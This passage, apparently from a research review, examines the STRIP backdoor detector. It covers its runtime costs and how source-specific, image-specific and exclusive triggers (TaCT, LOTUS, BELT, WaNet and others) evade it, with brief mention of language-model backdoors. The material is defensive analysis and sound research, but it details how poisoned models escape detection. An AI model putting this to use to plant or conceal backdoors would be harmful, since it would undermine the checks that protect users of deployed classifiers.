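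The rule uses only clean scores, so it can't show whether N is large enough for triggered scores. Gao and colleagues checked this on GTSRB by varying N from 2 to 100. With about 10 or more blends, the highest triggered score was always below the lowest clean score. But that trigger worked on 100% of images. When a trigger never fails, every blend has almost no entropy, so even a few blends give a reliable score.

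A less reliable trigger needs more blends. Suppose the trigger fails on a fifth of the blends, each failure has 1 bit of entropy, the other blends have none, and the threshold is 0.25 bits. Triggered inputs score 0.2 bits on average, so STRIP should catch most of them. With 10 blends, three or more failures put an input above the threshold, which happens 32% of the time. With 100 blends, it takes at least 26 failures, which happens 9% of the time. The clean scores could level off well before 100 blends, so they wouldn't show the defender that using 10 blends misses more than three times as many attacks as using 100.

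Gao and colleagues measured nearly all their error rates with 100 blends, but their running times with 10 or 20. On traffic signs, they showed that the smaller number was enough. They report no error rates for text with 20 blends, and a blend is most likely to lose part of the trigger in text. The published FARs for text may therefore be too low for a system that runs at the published speed.

Later researchers have mostly kept to the larger number. In 2026, *SpeechGuard* used 100 clips as overlays, *Temporal Poisoning* averaged over 100 blends, and *TimeGuard*, a study of forecasting models, drew 100 overlays per input from a pool of 10,000. Using so many blends makes sense for comparing detectors, where speed matters little, but it means few published results show how well STRIP detects triggers with an N small enough for a busy system.

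### Running time

Gao and colleagues timed the test on a Tesla K80, an older graphics processor (GPU) that Google Colab provided for free. Testing a traffic sign with ResNet20 took 6.125 milliseconds, with 0.1 spent producing ten blends and 6.025 running the model on them. Classifying the sign without STRIP took 4.63 milliseconds.

The paper describes STRIP as taking "1.32 times longer" than ordinary inference. That figure is the time for the STRIP test alone, 6.125 milliseconds, divided by the time for ordinary inference, 4.63 milliseconds. The system still has to classify the original image. Running the two one after the other takes 10.76 milliseconds, or 2.3 times as long as without STRIP.

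The table extends this calculation to text and speech, assuming that the published times for STRIP-ViTA also leave out the original prediction. All times are in milliseconds.

| Task and model | N | Ordinary inference | STRIP test | Test ÷ inference | Both in sequence | Total ÷ inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet20 | 10 | 4.63 | 6.125 | 1.32 | 10.76 | 2.3 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 20 | 11.77 | 49.33 | 4.19 | 61.10 | 5.2 |
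| Consumer Complaint, LSTM | 20 | 83.56 | 117.8 | 1.41 | 201.36 | 2.4 |
| Speech Commands, 1D CNN | 10 | 1.58 | 2.56 | 1.62 | 4.14 | 2.6 |

(For IMDB, Gao and colleagues give the ratio as 4.24, but their own times give 4.19.)

The ratio for Consumer Complaint, 1.41, may be low mainly because ordinary inference on that dataset is surprisingly slow. Both text models are bidirectional LSTMs, and the complaints are only one and a half times as long as the film reviews, yet ordinary inference takes seven times as long. If inference time grew in proportion to text length, it would be about 18 milliseconds, and the test would take six to seven times as long as that.

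Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP-ViTA is acceptable even for real-time uses such as reading traffic signs. Their measured times support this for small models. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and the 10.76 milliseconds for a traffic sign are well within that limit, even on an old GPU.

Few independent timings of STRIP exist. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the time per image for their own detector and several others, including STRIP, on CIFAR10 with ResNet-18, running the others with default settings. They conclude that TED++ takes about as long as the earlier methods, which puts STRIP in roughly the same range as the other detectors. Their comparison doesn't test the ratios that Gao and colleagues reported, which come from other models and smaller values of N.

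### Waiting time and total computation

Ten blends take only 1.3 times as long as one image because Gao and colleagues ran them through the GPU together. A GPU can process many small images at once, and a single image leaves most of it idle. The ten blends averaged about 0.6 milliseconds each, compared with 4.63 milliseconds for an image on its own.

STRIP adds N forward passes (runs of the model) to the computation for each input. It also increases latency, the time a user waits for an answer. Running the passes in parallel reduces the added latency but not the total computation.

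The system could reduce latency by processing the original image in the same batch as its ten blends, instead of running the prediction and the test in sequence. If the extra image adds 0.6 milliseconds, the prediction and the test together would take about 6.7 milliseconds, or 1.5 times as long as ordinary inference. Gao and colleagues also suggest running the blends on N separate copies of the model, which would reduce latency further but require more hardware. The IMDB version can't process a review and its blends in one batch, because it needs the model's prediction for the review before it can choose overlays from the opposite class.

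Running the blends in parallel helps much less on a busy server, which already groups requests from many users into batches and so has little idle capacity. At 0.6 milliseconds per image, such a server could classify about 1,660 traffic signs a second without STRIP, about 150 with 10 blends per sign, and only 16 with 100 blends. To keep up with the same number of requests, the operator would need 11 times the hardware with 10 blends and 101 times with 100.

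How serious this is depends on how much computation a forward pass takes. For a traffic-sign model with fewer than 300,000 parameters, 11 passes still take little computation. For large language models, *SpecGuard* regards even one extra pass per query as an obstacle. *When the World Lies* (2026) adapted STRIP to controllers that plan each action with a learned model of their surroundings. With eight blends, the controller must run its full planning procedure nine times for every action, which the paper calls impractical for real-time control. A variant that takes less computation skips the planning and compares the blends right after the encoder, the part of the network that turns the camera image into an internal summary.

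For ordinary classifiers, STRIP can save computation by stopping early, without changing any decision. Entropy is never negative, so the sum over the blends never decreases. Once it exceeds N times the threshold, the final average must be above the threshold, and the test can accept the input. In the CIFAR10 experiment with the small trigger, N was 100 and the threshold 0.28 bits, so the test can stop when the sum exceeds 28 bits. A typical clean image, at 0.97 bits per blend, reaches that point after about 29 blends. For the traffic signs, with a threshold of 0.081 bits and a mean of 0.53, about 16 of the 100 blends are enough. Running the blends in batches of ten would keep most of the speed of parallel processing. Inputs that STRIP flags still need all 100 blends, but they are a small share of inputs in normal use.

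## Triggers that work only on some source classes

STRIP can't distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones if both have the same entropy. More blends and a better threshold make its scores less noisy but don't fix this. A source-specific trigger can cause this problem even if the attacker doesn't know about STRIP, because the trigger works only alongside features of a source class, and an overlay from another class can obscure those features.

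Suppose a trigger makes the model classify cats as horses but doesn't change how it classifies ships. When STRIP blends a triggered cat with a ship, the cat and trigger together favor "horse", while the ship and trigger together favor "ship", because the model learned to classify ships with the trigger as ships. The prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for a clean cat blended with a ship.

### How the model learns to require a source class

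Poisoning images from a single class doesn't necessarily make a backdoor source-specific. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added triggered images from one class of traffic signs to the GTSRB training set, labelled as the target class. The trigger then worked on 54.6% of images across all classes, and on 95.8% when the poisoned images came from ten classes. It also worked at least 98.7% of the time on random images that belonged to no class. These models had learned to predict the target class from the trigger, separately from the image's other features, which is the behaviour STRIP relies on.

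To stop the trigger from working on other classes, the attacker adds triggered images from those classes to the training data with their correct labels. Tang and colleagues call these cover images. With a small number of cover images, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With more, the rates were 98.0% and 4.7%.

This attacker only needs to contribute some of the training data. They don't control training, so they are weaker than the attacker in STRIP's threat model.

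### The authors' own test

Gao and colleagues excluded source-specific triggers from their threat model but tested one anyway. They used the eight-layer CIFAR10 network and a small trigger that STRIP had detected in every case when the trigger was input-agnostic. They gave the trigger seven source classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog and frog) and made "horse" the target class. The model classified 85.56% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.27% for a model without a backdoor. The trigger worked on 98.20% of source-class images, but only on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks.

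They then scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two entropy distributions differed but overlapped. The authors concluded that STRIP could probably detect such triggers if the defender had some triggered samples for comparison, but their threat model rules this out. They wrote that STRIP appears to be ineffective under that model and left the problem to future work.

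That may be slightly too pessimistic. A defender can still set the threshold from clean images alone and catch any triggered images that fall below it. Because of the overlap, the defender can't tell how many that will be, or whether a higher threshold would be worth the extra false alarms. Gao and colleagues give no error rates for this test, so it is unclear how well STRIP still detected triggered images.

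Using seven source classes also made the test easier for STRIP. If the overlays come equally from all ten classes, seven in ten show a source class and so don't conflict with the trigger. One in ten shows a horse, which supports the target class. Only the two in ten that show a ship or a truck work against the backdoor.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a blend of a triggered input has an entropy of 0 if the overlay comes from a source class or the target class, and 1 bit otherwise. A blend of a clean input has an entropy of 0 if the overlay belongs to the same class as the input, and 1 bit otherwise. With equally common classes, the average scores are:

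| Dataset and number of source classes | Triggered input (bits) | Clean input (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, seven | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR10, one | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| GTSRB, one | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With seven source classes, a triggered input would score below the 0.28-bit threshold that Gao and colleagues used for the input-agnostic form of this trigger, but with one source class it would be almost indistinguishable from a clean input. Real blends do not match this calculation exactly, and the overlap in Gao and colleagues' test shows that some triggered images scored higher than the calculation suggests.

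A trigger with many source classes is also less specific in practice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) varied the number of source classes on CIFAR10 and GTSRB in *CASSOCK*, a paper on source-specific attacks that STRIP's first author co-wrote. As the number grew, the trigger also worked more often on the remaining classes. The researchers suggest this is probably because the model learns a more source-agnostic rule. The test with seven source classes was therefore closer to STRIP's intended use than a test with one would have been.

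### An independent test with one source class

Tang and colleagues tested STRIP on triggers that work on only one source class, using their targeted contamination attack (TaCT). For GTSRB, they used a network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. They ran Gao and colleagues' released code on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, and did the same for CIFAR10.

They fix the share of triggered images that STRIP must catch and measure the false rejection rate (FRR), whereas Gao and colleagues fix the FRR and measure how many triggered images STRIP misses. The table gives the FRR for input-agnostic triggers, for source-specific triggers, and for a modified version of STRIP that takes all its overlays from the source class.

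| Triggered images caught | GTSRB, input-agnostic | GTSRB, source-specific | GTSRB, source-class overlays | CIFAR10, input-agnostic | CIFAR10, source-specific | CIFAR10, source-class overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.82% | 75.4% | 54.2% | 0% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| 99% | 4.66% | 95.7% | 66.6% | 0% | 71.8% | 39.4% |
| 99.5% | 6.60% | 96.9% | 71.6% | 0% | 95.7% | 74.6% |

To catch 95% of the source-specific attacks on GTSRB, STRIP would have to reject three-quarters of all clean traffic signs. A detector that flagged images at random would reject 95%, so STRIP is better than chance but useless at this setting. On CIFAR10, STRIP still separates clean images from triggered ones fairly well, and the three settings in the table imply an AUROC of at least 75%, but an FRR of 21.6% is far too high for most systems. The figures start at a detection rate of 95%, so they don't show how many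 attacks a defender would catch at an FRR of 1%.

Tang and colleagues designed both the attack and a rival detector, so they had an interest in STRIP failing. But their results for input-agnostic triggers suggest that they ran it properly. On CIFAR10, STRIP caught 99.5% of triggered images without a false alarm, in line with the original paper. On GTSRB, it did worse than in Gao and colleagues' tests, where it caught every triggered image at an FRR of 0.5%, but the two groups used different networks. In any case, the results for source-specific triggers agree with what Gao and colleagues had already conceded.

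### Why the failure was worse on traffic signs

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to their number of classes. STRIP draws its overlays from all classes, and the trigger is likely to survive only when the overlay comes from the source class. About one overlay in ten comes from the source class when there are ten classes, and about one in 43 when there are 43.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained when every overlay came from the source class. At a detection rate of 95%, the FRR was then 54.2% on GTSRB and 11.3% on CIFAR10. The networks and the cover images also differed between the datasets. Clean traffic signs had scores closer to zero than clean CIFAR10 images in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so even a small rise in the entropy of triggered signs could hide them among the clean ones.

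Using source-class overlays improved STRIP, but on GTSRB the modified version still had to reject more than half of the clean images, so overlays from other classes were not the only problem. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to interference between the two images, which destroys some features of the source class even when both images show that class. For example, two photographs of a stop sign taken from different distances can blend into something that no longer looks much like either.

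Overlaying source-class images also causes false alarms. A clean image from the source class stays recognisable when blended with others of its class, so it gets a low entropy score. If clean images are spread evenly over CIFAR10's ten classes, a tenth of them come from the source class, which could account for most of the 11.3% FRR on that dataset. On GTSRB, source-class images would make up only about 2% of clean images, too few to explain an FRR of 54.2%.

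A defender would need to know the source class to use the modified version. Without knowing it, they could run STRIP once for each possible class, but this would multiply the computation by 10 on CIFAR10 and by 43 on GTSRB, and each run would add false alarms.

### Malware that protects only its own family

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, applied the same idea to software that classifies Android apps as malicious or benign. They reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting other people's malware. In their attack, the trigger completes a pattern that the attacker's own apps already share. The classifier then accepts those apps as benign, but still classifies most other malware with the same trigger as malicious. The source is therefore one family of malware rather than the whole malicious class.

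The dataset contained 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malware samples from 400 families. The classifier represented each app by the presence or absence of 10,000 features, and an average app had about 50 of them. STRIP mixed each tested app's feature list with those of 100 clean apps. Yang and colleagues first tested it on a universal trigger, which helps any malware evade the classifier and worked 99.98% of the time, and then on selective triggers for three families. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered apps missed, at two FRR settings.

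| Trigger | AUROC | FAR at an FRR of 3% | FAR at an FRR of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 80.1% | 97.0% | 33.5% |
| Selective, Mobisec family | 48.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% |
| Selective, Leadbolt family | 39.6% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Selective, Tencentprotect family | 47.2% | 98.0% | 89.9% |

At an FRR of 3%, STRIP did no better, even on the universal trigger, than flagging 3% of all apps at random, which would miss 97% of the triggered ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the features are sparse. Adding two short lists of features can produce an app unlike any in the training data, which makes the classifier uncertain even when the trigger is present. The classifier also has only two classes, which limits the entropy to 1 bit. The poor results at this setting therefore don't show whether selective triggers are harder to detect than universal ones.

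At an FRR of 15%, STRIP had some success against the universal trigger, but it missed more than 85% of the apps with selective triggers, which is worse than random flagging. For the Leadbolt family, triggered apps tended to have higher entropy than clean ones.

However, most of the triggered apps in these tests were probably not attacks. The 2,000 triggered samples included both malware and benign apps, and a benign app needs no trigger to pass as benign. The results list only 48 apps in the Mobisec family, 210 in Leadbolt and 142 in Tencentprotect. Unless the researchers used apps more than once, at most 2.4% of the triggered samples in the Mobisec test belonged to the family the trigger was meant to protect. The tests show that STRIP doesn't recognise apps that merely contain a selective trigger, but they give little evidence of how well it detects apps from the protected family.

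### Narrower attacks without a STRIP measurement

In the *CASSOCK* paper, Wang and colleagues state that source-specific attacks evade STRIP, but they cite Tang and colleagues for this claim and tested their own attacks on three other defences. Counting both papers as evidence of STRIP's failure would therefore count the same experiment twice.

An attacker can also make the trigger work on only part of a source class. In *LOTUS*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues propose an attack that divides the images of one class into groups and gives each group its own trigger. A trigger works only on images from its own group, and adding a second group's trigger stops it from working. The groups can be based on visible features, such as the type of bird, or on features inside the network that people can't interpret.

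Cheng and colleagues claim that this attack evades 13 detection and mitigation techniques, but that total doesn't measure STRIP's performance. By the reasoning above, this attack should be even harder for STRIP to detect than TaCT is. Even an overlay from the source class could disrupt the backdoor, because it may belong to the wrong group. If so, STRIP would again give the triggered input a score close to that of a clean input.

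### What the restriction costs the attacker

One argument in STRIP's favor is that a source-specific trigger is less useful to an attacker than one that works on any class. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker targeting specific inputs might prefer an adversarial example, which requires no tampering with the model. They also note that the attack is harder in collaborative learning, where one participant can't relabel or alter other participants' images.

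The point about collaborative learning is sound when each participant holds different classes, because the attacker may then lack the images needed to make cover images. It doesn't apply to a provider who trains the whole model. The comparison with adversarial examples is less convincing, because the attacker can still choose a physical object as the trigger for a source-specific backdoor.

Many attackers also don't need a trigger that works on every class. Someone who wants to enter a building as another person needs the trigger to work only on their own face, and a malware author needs it to work only on their own apps. An attacker who wants cars to miss stop signs doesn't need it to work on speed limit signs.

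There can still be a cost in reliability, because the same pattern must change the prediction on some classes and leave it alone on others. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing a simple source-specific attack, in which all triggers look the same during training, with their improved design. The "side effect" is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model also assigns to the target class. (They call it the false positive rate, but it has nothing to do with false alarms by a detector.)

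| Dataset | Simple attack: success | Simple attack: side effect | Improved attack: success | Improved attack: side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.18% | 5.6% | 99.12% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.84% | 13.7% | 95.28% | 1.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.44% | 15.1% | 95.92% | 2.3% |
| LFW (faces) | 48.7% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |

The simple attack supports the reply, especially on faces, where suppressing the side effect halved the attack's success rate. The improved attack removes most of this disadvantage, although its 86.1% success rate on faces is still well below the 100% that input-agnostic triggers often reach. Results also vary between families in the malware study, where the Leadbolt trigger worked on 92.7% of that family and 8.7% of other malware, while the Tencentprotect trigger worked on 95.4% of its family and 50.0% of other malware.

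Side effects rarely help the defender, who doesn't have the trigger and so can't observe them. They matter mainly if the trigger is a common object. If ordinary visitors wear glasses like the attacker's and the system keeps mistaking them for the same person, someone may become suspicious. A source-specific backdoor carries less of this risk than an input-agnostic one, even if it has some side effects.

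### Examining the lowest scores offline

Gao and colleagues suggest that the defender could collect inputs and examine those with extremely low entropy, which are more likely to contain the trigger. This doesn't require a sharp boundary between clean and triggered inputs, as long as triggered inputs are concentrated enough among the lowest scores that a person looking through them has a reasonable chance of finding one.

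The number of images a reviewer would have to check depends on the model. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 stored images are triggered. At the setting that catches 95% of attacks, Tang and colleagues' results for CIFAR10 imply that the reviewer would have to check about 2,230 images to find 95 triggered ones, or about one triggered image in every 24. For GTSRB, the reviewer would have to check about 7,560 images, or one triggered image in every 80. Sorting the traffic signs by entropy would hardly help, since one in every 100 stored images is triggered anyway.

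The reviewer doesn't need to find 95% of the attacks, though. One image with an odd sticker might be enough to make them suspect a backdoor, and the very lowest scores may contain a higher share of triggered images than these averages suggest. The suggestion is therefore reasonable for a visible trigger and a model like the one with seven source classes. It is of little use if the trigger looks natural or if triggered inputs tend to score higher than clean ones, as with the Leadbolt apps. An offline check also detects an attack too late to stop it.

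### Detectors that use internal representations

The last reply is that a defender with access to the model's internals can use another detector. Tang and colleagues propose one called SCAn, for statistical contamination analyser. It uses the representation of each image, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The method assumes that the representation r of an image in class t is a sum:

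r = μₜ + ε

Here μₜ is the part all images of the class share, and ε is the variation between images, such as differences in lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class. The images that a backdoored model assigns to the target class form two groups, genuine and triggered, each with its own shared part.

SCAn estimates the normal variation from clean images. It then splits the images of each class into the two groups that best fit the model and compares the fit of two groups with that of one:

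J = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

The sum runs over the images in the class, S is the covariance matrix of ε, and μⱼ is the shared part of the group that contains the image. J is large if splitting the class fits the representations much better. A class whose J is far above those of the other classes is probably the target class. SCAn flags an incoming image if its class is suspicious and the image falls into the group with fewer known clean images.

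On source-specific triggers, SCAn caught 95% of triggered images at an FRR of 0.32% on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR10, while STRIP's FRR was 75.4% and 21.6%. Activation clustering, like SCAn, uses internal representations, but it still flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR10 when finding 95% of the target classes. It looks for two separate clusters within a class, and a source-specific backdoor makes them overlap. SCAn can do better because it estimates normal variation from all classes.

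SCAn is not a direct replacement for STRIP, because it needs more than the model's outputs, which may be all that STRIP's defender can see. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn must also process about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, which is far too many if each one can open a door lock. STRIP can flag the first triggered image.

SCAn is also less effective against later attacks. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 poisoned training sets for each attack. For the simple source-specific attack, it detected 64% of the sets on CIFAR10 and 61% on GTSRB, much less than Tang and colleagues' results would suggest. This is possibly because Wang and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the source class, or about 250 images on CIFAR10, compared with 1,000 in Tang and colleagues' tests, so SCAn had fewer triggered images from which to recognise a second group. For the attack that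 better balanced success and side effects, detection fell to 35% on CIFAR10 and 31% on GTSRB. When the trigger consisted of features from the target class itself, SCAn detected 3% of the poisoned sets on CIFAR10 and none on GTSRB.

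## Triggers that change with the input or break under blending

A trigger that works on images of every class can still fail on STRIP's blends. Blending changes both the trigger's pixels and the picture around it, and an attacker can build a backdoor that stops working after either change.

### A trigger that fits only one image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) proposes an attack in which a second network computes a separate trigger for each image. The attacker also trains the classifier to answer correctly when an image carries a trigger made for another image, so that each trigger works only on its own image. This requires control over training, which the attacker has under STRIP's threat model.

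| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The last column shows that a mismatched trigger rarely changes the prediction. When Nguyen and Tran left out the training on wrong triggers, the figure in that column fell to about 10% on CIFAR10, as expected if any trigger worked on any image.

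They explain the effect on STRIP in the same way. The overlay changes the image's content, so the trigger no longer matches it and the backdoor does not activate. They report that triggered inputs had high entropies, in a similar range to those of a clean model, and support this with entropy plots for the three datasets. They give no detection rate, number of blends, blending weights or threshold.

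The second image is probably what disables the trigger in a blend, because the pattern itself tolerates a loss of detail. Nguyen and Tran also blurred the CIFAR10 images, which cut accuracy on clean images to 69.30%, but the trigger still produced the target class 99.61% of the time. Some blurred images might have been assigned to that class without a trigger, so the more informative test is on a model in which every class has a different target and the attack succeeds only if the model labels each class as the next one. With blurring, the attack on that model succeeded 66.63% of the time and clean accuracy was 68.37%, so the trigger apparently still worked on nearly every image that the model could recognise.

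It is harder to say how well STRIP did on these models, because two groups of scores can cover much the same range and still differ a good deal. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 bit and a standard deviation of 0.3, and triggered scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The two histograms would overlap visibly, yet the AUROC would be 92%. STRIP would catch 16% of triggered inputs at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, and 51% at an FRR of 5%. A defender would want to know whether overlapping scores reflect a case like this or one in which STRIP does no better than chance.

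### A faint pattern for each image

Li, Li and colleagues also give each image its own trigger, but their attacker only needs to add poisoned images to the training set. An encoder network hides a short piece of text in the image as faint noise. They tested the attack on images of 224 by 224 pixels, larger than those used to test STRIP. The images came from a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and from a set of 100 people's faces in MS-Celeb-1M. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the ImageNet pictures and 100% of the faces, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

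They ran STRIP with its default settings on this attack and on two older ones that use the same trigger for every image. Their attack had the highest entropy, so they call it more resistant. They chart the entropy scores but give no detection rate. They also compare the attacks with each other, whereas STRIP compares an input's entropy with that of clean inputs. A triggered image can score higher than one with an ordinary patch and still fall below the threshold, in which case STRIP flags it.

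Li, Li and colleagues attribute STRIP's difficulty to its assumption that all triggered images share one trigger, but their results support this explanation only on ImageNet. When they put the noise made for one image on another, the attack success rate dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces. They suggest that faces are similar enough for a trigger made for one to work on another. If so, a poor match between trigger and image can't explain much of the higher entropy on faces. The faintness of the noise may matter more, since blending weakens it further.

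*RPP*, which proposes a competing detector, later reported the missing detection rates, though with other models and settings. With balanced classes, STRIP caught 48.6% of inputs with the image-specific noise trigger and wrongly flagged 19.7% of clean ones. For an ordinary patch, it caught 98.5% and wrongly flagged 10.3%. STRIP therefore did better than random flagging on the noise trigger, but it raised far too many false alarms for most uses.

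STRIP did even worse on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image as its trigger. It flagged 13.3% of the warped images and 29.9% of the clean ones. Blending weakens this trigger because the defender mixes a warped image with an unwarped one, so only part of the blended image carries the trigger.

STRIP's results on audio show a similar contrast. *STEP* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, tested STRIP on a model that identifies speakers. STRIP's AUROC was 99.97% when the trigger was an added tone and 100% for another added sound. It was only 76.23% for TrojanRoom, which transforms the recording instead of adding a fixed sound, and 76.56% for EmoBack, which uses the speaker's emotion as the trigger. Even on these two attacks, STRIP performed well above chance.

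### A backdoor that accepts only the exact trigger

An attacker can also keep one visible trigger for all images and make the model less tolerant of changes to it. Backdoored models normally also respond to damaged or incomplete copies of the trigger. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call these copies fuzzy triggers and argue that many defences depend on them. STRIP depends on them because blending always alters the trigger. In their attack, some training images carry an incomplete trigger and keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore anything but the complete pattern.

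They measure how selective a backdoor is by searching for the largest change to the trigger that still leaves it working:

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(r√K)

Here δ_max is the largest such change they find, r is the range of allowed pixel values, δ_b is the largest change possible within that range, and K is the number of pixels in the trigger. The double bars stand for the overall size of a change. Exclusivity is 0 if even the largest possible change leaves the trigger working, and it approaches 1 if the slightest change disables the trigger.

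One paper tested seven defences, including STRIP. The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR10 images, a ResNet-18 network and a six-by-six-pixel patch. The paper applied its method in two settings, one where the attacker can only supply training data and one where the attacker controls all of training.

| Backdoor | Attack success rate | Exclusivity | Size of δ_max | Clean and triggered entropy |
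|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 100.00% | 0.00% | 7.76 | Clear gap |
| BELT, data only | 99.98% | 84.55% | 6.68 | Large overlap |
| BELT, full control of training | 100.00% | 87.09% | 6.36 | Large overlap |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that BELT makes STRIP ineffective, but like Nguyen and Tran, they show entropy distributions without giving a detection rate. STRIP did separate clean from triggered images on the ordinary backdoor, which served as a control, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its failure on the other two.

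The exclusivity figures are less informative than they look. The largest change the backdoor tolerated shrank by only 14% in one version of the attack and 18% in the other, but the exponent in the formula turns this into a rise in exclusivity from 0% to more than 84%. The search also looks for the one large change that the backdoor tolerates best, while STRIP applies many random ones. For the image-specific triggers of Nguyen and Tran, Qiu and colleagues measured an exclusivity of only 6.18% on CIFAR10, although those triggers had produced high entropies under STRIP. A backdoor can therefore have low exclusivity and still be hard for STRIP to detect.

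Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that small disturbances can disable a very selective backdoor. This matters little to an attacker who uploads an image file directly, but a sticker on a road sign is more likely to fail because the camera sees it from different distances and in different light. Image-specific triggers are also awkward to use outdoors, because the attacker has to compute the pattern for a picture that the camera hasn't taken yet. These attacks are therefore a more serious problem for STRIP where attackers control the digital input.

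### Position, contrast and training

In their survey, Li, Ma and colleagues give a simpler account of when STRIP fails. They write that it works if the trigger is in a corner, or at least doesn't overlap too much with the main content of the image. If the trigger lies across a handwritten digit, for example, they expect detection to fail because the perturbation also changes the trigger's texture. They offer no experiment to support this.

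Gao and colleagues had already published results that contradict this claim. At an FRR of 1%, STRIP missed none of the inputs with a heart covering the whole digit, but missed 1.85% of those with a small square in the corner. It also detected the Hello Kitty picture, which covered the entire image.

A trigger's position could still matter indirectly. On MNIST, an overlay adds almost nothing to a trigger in the corner but draws a second digit across one in the centre. Li, Ma and colleagues are right that this changes the trigger's texture, but the model may still recognise it. In photographs, the corners usually contain detail too, so a trigger there has less of an advantage.

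Contrast is more likely to matter, but the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues detected nearly every trigger that was 90% transparent. In other tests, STRIP had more trouble with faint, widespread triggers. In *NCCR* (2025), for example, its detection score on CIFAR10 was 0.99 for a patch and 0.74 for a semi-transparent pattern.

The adapted version of STRIP in *When the World Lies* suggests why contrast alone doesn't settle the matter. This version checks whether a controller keeps choosing similar actions when the defender blends other images into its camera view. Its AUROC was 100% for a patch but 72% for a trigger added faintly to the image. When the researchers compared the outputs of the controller's encoder instead of the actions, the AUROC for the faint trigger rose to 100%. Blending hadn't erased the trigger, then, since the encoder still responded to it. (The attacker had trained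 this encoder to give almost the same output for every triggered image, so other backdoors might not leave such a clear trace.)

BELT provides the best evidence on what determines whether STRIP works, because it compares an ordinary and a selective backdoor that use the same kind of patch and have practically the same attack success rate. The two differ in their training, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs go from clearly separated for the ordinary backdoor to largely overlapping for the selective one. STRIP's success therefore depends mainly on how much alteration to the trigger and its surroundings the model has learned to tolerate. Position and contrast affect how much an overlay alters the trigger, but a model trained on a faint or central trigger can still learn to recognise it in a blend.

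Gao and colleagues' principle that stronger attacks are easier to detect holds if "stronger" means that the trigger keeps working under disturbance. *Low-ASR Backdoors* found that triggers with a high success rate kept their effect as the perturbation grew, so in ordinary backdoors a high success rate and this robustness often go together. But BELT and the image-specific triggers show that an attacker can have a success rate above 99% on unmixed images even though the trigger is less reliable on blends.

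The same condition applies to triggers that aren't patterns. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model's backdoor depends on the length of the text, and STRIP exposed it only if the added words brought the total length into the triggering range.

### What an attack paper can show about STRIP

One well-documented case of evasion is enough to refute a claim that STRIP detects every input-agnostic trigger, but it is weak evidence of how often STRIP would fail against the backdoors that attackers use. The designers of an attack choose the trigger, the model and the training, and they have a reason to publish the combination that gets past STRIP, because an attack it caught easily would make a less interesting paper.

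Researchers who propose an attack also run the defence themselves, and they seldom put as much effort into it as into the attack. Li, Li and colleagues left STRIP at its defaults, although it was developed on much smaller images. In the same study, they tried several settings for another defence and kept the one that worked best against their attack, because its original settings came from a different dataset, a reason that would also have justified tuning STRIP.

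The blending weights are the obvious setting to vary. STRIP needs an overlay strong enough to disturb a clean image but weak enough to leave the backdoor working, and testing an attack at only one strength can't show that no such overlay exists. A lighter overlay might let an image-specific trigger work again, for example, but it would also leave more clean images recognisable and so lower their entropy scores. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring the AUROC at several strengths, which would also show whether the attack defeats STRIP in general or only one configuration of it. The defender couldn't choose the best strength this way, having no triggered images.

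*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), another attack paper, sets STRIP's threshold on clean validation images for an FRR of 5%. It then reports the share of clean inputs that STRIP blocks and the attack success rate that remains after detection. Even with a fixed configuration, these two numbers are more useful than a histogram because they measure both the defence's false alarms and its effect on the attack.

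*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests STRIP against an attack that adds a component to the network to detect a hidden regularity in the exact pixel values. The attacker inserts the trigger by changing each value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ma and colleagues ran STRIP on 20 images from a single class, with and without the trigger. The entropy scores looked alike in both cases and STRIP flagged none of the images, so they concluded that STRIP cannot detect the attack.

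If STRIP flags none of 20 triggered images, its true detection rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level, and other classes might give different results. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they set the threshold, and 20 clean images are far too few to check an FRR of 1%.

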